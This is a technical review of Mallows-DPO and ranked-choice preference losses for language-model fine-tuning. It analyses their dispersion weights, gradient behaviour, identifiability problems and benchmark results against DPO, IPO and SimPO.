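### The jump at zero margin

Mallows-DPO-φ has a technical problem at the start of training. In the ranking model, two different items are always a whole number of places apart, and at least one, so the pair-probability formula is never needed at s = 0. But in training, βΔ can take any value, and it starts at exactly 0.

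g jumps at a margin of zero, where its formula contains 0/0. At φ = 0.5, g approaches 0.443 as the margin nears zero from below and 0.557 as the margin nears zero from above. The jump grows as φ shrinks. At φ = 0.05, which Chen and colleagues use in one experiment, the two limits are 0.281 and 0.719.

Gradient descent uses only the slope on one side or the other, so the jump does not affect its updates. At φ = 0.5, the loss drops by 0.23 when a pair crosses from a slightly negative to a slightly positive margin, but the slopes on the two sides are similar (0.26 and 0.20 per unit of βΔ). Training therefore moves pairs in the right direction once something has moved their margins off zero.

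Chen and colleagues propose two ways to smooth the function. The first replaces g(s) with σ(−s log φ(x)), which equals 0.5 at s = 0 and agrees with g at s = 1, where both equal 1/(1 + φ(x)). The resulting loss, −log σ(c(x)βΔ/2), is Mallows-DPO-θ with half the β, so with this smoothing the two versions of the method differ only in the setting of β.

The second smoothing fits a cubic polynomial to g on an interval around zero and keeps g outside it. The interval extends on each side by either a fixed distance, such as 0.1, or −2 log φ(x), which is about 1.4 at φ = 0.5. Outside the interval, g approaches 1 more slowly than the sigmoid replacement does, so training continues to push harder on pairs the model already orders correctly. For example, at φ = 0.5 and a gap of 5, g is 0.934 and the sigmoid is 0.970.

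### What the weight does during training

Chen and colleagues say c(x) gives more influence to prompts on which annotators agree. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), a survey with several of the same authors, adds that giving disputed pairs less weight prevents overfitting. This is accurate at the start of training, but the effect later reverses.

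The size of the gradient of the Mallows-DPO-θ loss with respect to Δ is

c(x)β × σ(−c(x)βΔ)

The first factor grows with c(x). The second shrinks as the model becomes confident in the preferred answer, and it shrinks faster when c(x) is large. With β = 0.1, the gradient is:

| Margin Δ | c = 2 (agreed) | c = 1 (same as DPO) | c = 0.5 (disputed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 | 0.196 | 0.088 | 0.037 |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.025 |
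| 10 | 0.0238 | 0.0269 | 0.0189 |
| 20 | 0.0036 | 0.0119 | 0.0134 |
| 40 | 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 0.0060 |

At first, the gradient for the agreed pair is four times as large as the gradient for the disputed one. The two are equal near Δ = 11.6, and by Δ = 20 the disputed pair's gradient is almost four times as large. In general, a small increase in c(x) strengthens the gradient only while σ(c(x)βΔ), the probability the model implies for the rater's choice, is below about 78%.

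The weight therefore works like a separate β for each prompt. Proposition 4 in the paper likewise implies that Mallows-DPO-θ is equivalent to DPO with a penalty of βc(x) for moving away from the reference model. Chen and colleagues describe the alternative form as weighting the reward by c(x), but their formula divides the reward by c(x), as the loss requires. A high weight makes the model learn a preference quickly and then keeps it closer to the reference model.

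Given enough ratings of every pair, Mallows-DPO-θ can, perhaps surprisingly, end up moving the model further than plain DPO on a disputed prompt. Suppose two answers are neighbours in the central ranking and the weights c(x) are exactly right. Raters prefer the better answer 80% of the time on a prompt with φ = 0.5, and 55% of the time on a more disputed prompt with φ = 0.9. With β = 0.1, plain DPO reaches a margin of 13.9 on the first prompt and 2.1 on the second, so it already moves the model much less on the disputed one. Mallows-DPO-θ reaches a margin of 10 on both, because c(x) accounts for the disagreement and the scaled reward depends only on rank.

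Real training may never get that close to its optimum. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models predict similarly strong preferences for pairs annotators disagree on and pairs they agree on, even when trained on every annotator's label. This supports Chen and colleagues' view that disagreement needs to be handled explicitly. It also means the plain DPO margins in this example are an ideal case.

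Proposition 5 of the Mallows-DPO paper also applies the per-prompt claim to Mallows-DPO-φ, but this is inconsistent with the loss in Theorem 3. The link function g already contains φ(x), and the proposition adds c(x), which counts dispersion twice. At φ = 0.5 and βΔ = 1, Theorem 3 gives a preference probability of 0.667, while the weighting in Proposition 5 gives 0.706. Only Mallows-DPO-θ is exactly DPO with a different β for each prompt.

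Other methods also vary β, but use different signals. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes ε-DPO, which sets β for each training pair based on how the model's preference for that pair responds to small changes in β. Zhao and colleagues show that another method, ORPO, implicitly contains a similar factor, which is larger when the model gives the rejected answer a high probability. That factor changes as the model learns, whereas the entropy weight in Mallows-DPO comes from a fixed model.

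### Why preference data cannot determine the weight

The preference Mallows-DPO-θ predicts depends only on the product of c(x) and the margin βΔ. If raters prefer one answer to another 80% of the time, it can fit that rate equally well with c = 1.386 and βΔ = 1, with c = 0.693 and βΔ = 2, or with c = 1 and βΔ = 1.386, which is plain DPO. For any prompt, doubling c(x) and halving the margins between all its answers leaves every prediction unchanged. A sufficiently flexible language model can produce either set of margins, so even unlimited comparisons cannot determine c(x).

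In the original ranking model, neighbours in the central ranking are exactly one place apart, so the rate at which raters order them correctly determines φ. The change of variables replaces this whole-number distance with βΔ, which can take values such as 0.3 or 7.2, and the loss does not favour whole numbers. The comparisons therefore cannot determine c(x) on their own, and Mallows-DPO uses entropy to supply the missing information.

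Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove a similar result for a different noise model. In their model, each answer has an average reward and a standard deviation that measures how much opinions of it vary. Multiplying all the averages and standard deviations by the same positive number changes no preference probability, so comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of either.

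Fang and colleagues solve this by collecting two extra labels for individual answers, which record whether the answer's quality exceeds a low threshold and whether it exceeds a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and an answer passes the first with probability 84% and the second with probability 50%. If its quality follows a normal distribution, the mean must be 1 and the standard deviation about 1. They generate the labels with other reward models or language-model judges, so the result depends on how well those judges reflect people's views.

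Chen and colleagues' argument for the factorization does not depend on recovering φ(x) from preference data. They argue that a reward based on relative rank is easier to interpret, and that a separate dispersion factor lets training use information about a prompt that plain DPO ignores. The factor could also depend on the user, so training could adapt to groups whose preferences vary by different amounts. With limited data and few passes over it, the weights also affect which pairs the model learns from first. Chen and colleagues leave open how the dispersion weight contributes to the method's performance and how to estimate it more accurately.

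## Test results for Mallows-DPO and its extension to ranked choices

Chen and colleagues tested Mallows-DPO on tasks ranging from a toy problem with five options to training an eight-billion-parameter chat model. It usually scored slightly higher than DPO. One possible reason is the dispersion weight. Another is that Mallows-DPO-φ uses a different link function from DPO, which could help even if φ were the same for every prompt.

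### Tests where prompts hardly differ

The toy problem is a bandit, a set of options ("arms") that each give a random reward. To compare two arms, Chen and colleagues drew a reward from each and preferred the arm with the larger reward. They trained on 16 such comparisons. The problem has no prompts, so they fixed φ at 0.05.

Arms 2 and 3 have an average reward of 16.5, compared with 15.5 for arm 1, just under 15 for arm 4 and about 1 for arm 5. But arm 1 happened to have the best record in the 16 comparisons, with five wins and one loss. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these results gives arm 1 a score 0.91 higher than those of arms 2 and 3. DPO divides that gap by β, so at β = 0.05 a fully trained model has a margin of about 18. This multiplies the reference model's odds of choosing arm 1 over arm 2 by tens of millions, although arm 2 has the higher average reward. Chen and colleagues call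 this reward collapse.

Mallows-DPO-φ kept some probability on the other good arms. It also earned a higher average reward than DPO at the same distance from the reference model, especially when β was small. This is probably because its link function jumps at zero. At φ = 0.05, a margin just above zero implies a 72% preference, while under Bradley–Terry, a margin of 0.91 implies 71%. Mallows-DPO-φ can therefore fit the comparisons without separating the arms much. These results come from one sample of 16 comparisons, and other samples might not favour the wrong arm.

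In the next test, GPT-2-large, a small language model from 2019, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier scored the results. Mallows-DPO-θ nearly matched DPO, unsurprisingly, since nearly all the dispersion weights for film reviews are close to 1. Mallows-DPO-φ reached the same accuracy as the other two while staying closer to the reference model. The link function again seems to explain this advantage better than the dispersion weights do.

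### Dialogue with human preferences

Chen and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on human preferences from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. GPT-4 compared its answers with a DPO-trained model's, judging each pair in both orders, and ties counted as half a win. Two of the test sets came from outside the training data: Stack Exchange questions, and Stanford Human Preferences, which covers subjects from cooking to legal advice. The table gives the win rates over DPO.

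| Test set | θ, β = 0.1 | θ, β = 0.5 | φ, β = 0.1 | φ, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue | 57.7% | 50.7% | 53.3% | 54.3% |
| Stack Exchange | 54.4% | 55.0% | 55.8% | 61.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 53.3% | 56.0% | 54.3% | 56.7% |

All twelve win rates are above 50%. The exact percentages are consistent with samples of about 300 comparisons, where chance can move a win rate by nearly six points either way, so most of the results, taken alone, would be hard to distinguish from a tie. The fact that all twelve are above 50% is stronger evidence, but they come from only four Mallows-DPO models, so one lucky training run would raise three of the rates.

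Chen and colleagues conclude that Mallows-DPO has a larger advantage on unfamiliar data. The average win rate is 55.8% on the two outside datasets and 54.0% on the dialogue data, but this difference is too small to confirm their conclusion.

The size of the gain also depends on the judge. When ArmoRM, a reward model that scores answers, replaced GPT-4, the win rate of Mallows-DPO-θ on the dialogue data rose to around 70%. A winning answer can also be a poor one. In one published example, GPT-4 preferred a Mallows-DPO-θ answer about dog food and heart disease that claimed there was "only one case" of dilated cardiomyopathy in dogs, although the condition is common in some breeds.

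### Llama-3-8B-Instruct

The largest model Chen and colleagues trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model generated five answers to each prompt in the UltraFeedback dataset. A reward model, ArmoRM, scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preferred and rejected answers for training. Chen and colleagues tested the trained model on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

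Chen and colleagues also added the dispersion weight to two other methods, IPO and SimPO. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one. SimPO has no reference model and averages each answer's log-probability over its length. The table shows length-controlled win rates, with the reported standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Without the weight | With the weight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
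| DPO | 42.55% (0.79) | 43.10% (0.77) | 0.55 |
| IPO | 43.38% (0.84) | 44.73% (0.87) | 1.35 |
| SimPO | 50.04% (0.77) | 51.89% (0.81) | 1.85 |

If the errors in each row were independent, a difference would have a standard error of 1.1 to 1.2 points. The gain over DPO is about half a standard error, and the gain over SimPO is about 1.7 standard errors. The true standard errors are probably smaller, because both models answered the same questions. Chen and colleagues also repeated the DPO comparison with ten random seeds, and Mallows-DPO had a higher average, a higher best score and a smaller variance. This is their best evidence that the gain over DPO, though small, is real.

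They also compared Mallows-DPO-θ with DPO at six combinations of β and learning rate.

| β | Learning rate | DPO | Mallows-DPO-θ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 37.14% | 37.37% | +0.23 |
| 0.05 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 40.08% | 41.08% | +1.00 |
| 0.01 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 27.42% | 29.65% | +2.23 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 36.09% | 37.66% | +1.57 |
| 0.05 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 40.56% | 39.75% | −0.81 |
| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 42.55% | 43.10% | +0.55 |

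Mallows-DPO-θ beat DPO in five of the six settings, with an average gain of 0.8 points. The largest gain came in the setting where both methods scored lowest. Ordinary tuning had a much larger effect. At the lower learning rate, changing β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised DPO's score by 6.5 points.

### Adding and removing the weight

Zhao and colleagues, three of whom also worked on Mallows-DPO, tested the weight as one component of a larger method, RainbowPO. They used the same base model, prompts and reward model. RainbowPO's other main components were a modified reference model and length normalisation, which divides the log-probability ratio of each answer by the answer's length. Two AI judges, GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B, gave the following length-controlled win rates.

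| Starting point | GPT-4, without → with the weight | Llama-3-70B, without → with the weight |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.88% → 41.14% | 57.78% → 60.06% |
| DPO with length normalisation | 44.27% → 45.92% | 61.37% → 61.88% |
| RainbowPO's other components | 48.52% → 51.66% | 63.37% → 63.94% |

Adding the weight to plain DPO lowered GPT-4's score and raised Llama's. Adding it to RainbowPO's other components raised GPT-4's score by 3.1 points, a large gain compared with reported deviations of about 0.8. Llama's score rose by only 0.6 points, and its win rate without length control fell slightly.

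Zhao and colleagues present a single comparison twice, as a 3.1-point gain from adding the weight last and as a 3.1-point loss from removing it. They also chose some settings by AlpacaEval 2 scores, which can inflate results on that benchmark. They have no explanation for why some components help only in combination.

### Choosing the best of several answers

All these methods learn from pairs, even when five answers are available. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) develops losses for raters who pick the best answer from a set or rank their top few. The Kendall and Spearman versions are awkward here because each choice requires a sum over all rankings compatible with it. The paper instead uses a distance called the Reverse Major Index, which Tang and Feng introduced in earlier work.

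This distance is a sum over pairs of neighbouring items in the observed ranking. If the central ranking puts a pair in the opposite order, the pair adds the number of items below its upper item in the observed ranking. With ABC as the central ranking, ACB has distance 1, because C is above B and has one item below it. BAC has distance 2, because B is above A and has two items below it.

As a measure of how wrong a ranking is, this is odd. BCA puts the best item last but has distance 1, less than BAC, which only swaps the top two. The benefit is a simple formula for choices. If a rater sees m answers, the probability of choosing a particular one is

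φ^k / (1 + φ + … + φ^(m−1))

where k is the number of better answers on offer. At φ = 0.5, raters choosing among A, B and C pick them with probabilities 0.571, 0.286 and 0.143. The formula holds for any set of answers, regardless of what else the language model could have written.

With two answers, the rater picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + φ), however far apart they are in the central ranking. At φ = 0.5, the rater picks A over C with probability 0.667, compared with 0.762 under Kendall distance. The model therefore can't represent some mistakes as easier to make than others. Tang and Feng suggest that relying only on order makes the model more robust to noisy feedback.

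### A loss with an upper limit

The negative logarithm of the choice probability is k × (−log φ(x)) plus a constant. As in Mallows-DPO, the language model's log-probability ratios replace the positions, so k becomes the number of answers that the model rates above the chosen one. This count changes in whole steps and gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Tang and Feng replace each step with a sigmoid, which for a single pair gives

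loss = −log φ(x) × σ(−βΔ)

They estimate the weight, −log φ(x), from entropy averaged over all the answers in the set. The weight multiplies the whole loss instead of the margin, so at any given margin, a pair's gradient is proportional to its weight. The reversal in Mallows-DPO-θ therefore does not happen.

The new loss cannot exceed −log φ(x), while DPO's can grow without limit. This difference matters most when a label is wrong, for example when a rater clicks the wrong button on a pair that the model has already learned to order correctly. The margin for that label is then strongly negative. The table gives the size of the gradient per unit of βΔ when −log φ(x) = 1.

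| βΔ | DPO loss | DPO gradient | Bounded loss | Bounded gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 0.993 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| −2 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

At βΔ = −5, DPO's gradient towards a wrong label is close to its maximum and about 150 times as large as the bounded loss's. But the bounded loss also has a very small gradient on correct labels when the model strongly prefers the wrong response. Its gradient is largest on pairs the model scores as nearly equal.

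With the bounded loss, unlike with DPO's, the model learns which answer most raters prefer but not how large the majority is. If 70% of raters prefer one answer, DPO's average loss is lowest at βΔ = 0.85, where the predicted preference is 70%. The average bounded loss keeps falling as the margin grows, just as it would if 99% of raters agreed. A different φ(x) changes how fast the model moves, but not where it would end up with enough training and flexibility.

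For rankings of the top two out of five answers, the loss has four terms and puts the most weight on getting the top of the ranking right. The comparison between the first and second answers has a weight of 4, and the three comparisons between the second answer and the rest each have a weight of 1.

### Results with ranked choices

Tang and Feng trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, again with five answers each, ranked by a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. To separate the effect of the noise model from that of the richer feedback, they also trained on the top-two rankings with the multinomial logit model, which extends Bradley–Terry to choices among several items. GPT-4.1-mini judged the responses on AlpacaEval 2, and both GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini judged those on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 technical problems.

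| Method and feedback | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, pairs | 41.24% | 40.24% | 32.6% | 25.9% |
| SimPO, pairs | 44.15% | 38.84% | 33.5% | 27.2% |
| Multinomial logit, top two | 40.12% | 47.69% | 35.8% | 24.9% |
| Reverse Major Index, pairs | 39.33% | 48.71% | 36.5% | 27.4% |
| Reverse Major Index, best of five | 39.19% | 51.17% | 36.3% | 25.4% |
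| Reverse Major Index, top two | 41.95% | 53.01% | 37.2% | 25.8% |

The top-two version beat DPO by 12.8 points on raw win rate but by only 0.7 after length control, and SimPO had the highest length-controlled win rate. Much of the raw gain probably comes from longer answers, which AI judges tend to favour. On Arena-Hard, the top-two version scored 4.6 points higher than DPO when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, but the two tied when GPT-5-mini was the judge.

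Results on other models were mixed. On Gemma-2-9B, the top-two version had a higher raw win rate than DPO (59.82% against 56.13%) but a lower length-controlled one (55.64% against 58.01%). On Mistral-7B, it had the highest win rates on both AlpacaEval 2 measures, with a length-controlled rate of 29.57% against 26.32% for SimPO and 23.32% for DPO. SimPO scored higher than the top-two version on Arena-Hard with the same model (19.3% against 16.9%).

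The case for keeping rankings whole is clearer. When Tang and Feng split the top-two rankings into every pair they imply and trained DPO on those pairs, the length-controlled win rate fell to 33.02%. Training also took 11.5 hours, compared with 3.5 for the top-two loss. A longer ranking did not help, as ranking the top four of five gave 39.92%, two points below the top-two version.

### Reward-model labels and missing controls

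In all the Llama experiments, a reward model supplied the preferences. It always gives the same answer the same score, so there is no disagreement between raters for φ(x) to describe, and the gains did not come from modeling human disagreement better. The weight may have helped by varying β between prompts. It could also have done harm, because it is highest when entropy is low, and the five answers sampled for such a prompt tend to be alike, with little difference between the best and the worst.

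Only the Pythia dialogue models learned from human preferences in a setting where opinions plausibly vary, and even there the amount of variation is uncertain. *MixDPO* (2026) describes a method that learns a distribution of β from the data instead of fixing one value. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the variance of that distribution shrank quickly, which suggests that a narrow range of preference strengths fits the data well, even though the entropy weights vary widely.

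Retraining with the weights randomly shuffled among prompts would show whether the weights need to match their prompts. If the shuffled weights worked as well, the benefit would come from varying the weights, not from measuring dispersion. For Mallows-DPO-θ, DPO is already the constant-weight control, because the weights average 1. For Mallows-DPO-φ and the Reverse Major Index losses, a run with constant φ would separate the effect of the loss's shape from that of the weight. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Tang and Feng report these tests on language models.

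No independent team appears to have replicated the Mallows-DPO results, and the largest model in these experiments has nine billion parameters. A broader comparison gives some reason for caution. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 alternatives, using five random seeds each. Mallows-DPO was not among them, but one of the alternatives also adapts β. On school mathematics problems, none of the alternatives was significantly better than DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. DPO's own scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across seeds, so the study could easily have missed gains as small as those reported for Mallows-DPO.

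Li also found that the ranking of methods can change with model size. SimPO was 10 points behind DPO at 1.5 billion parameters and 2 points ahead at 7 billion. A gain of a point or two on Llama-3-8B is therefore weak evidence of a gain on larger models.
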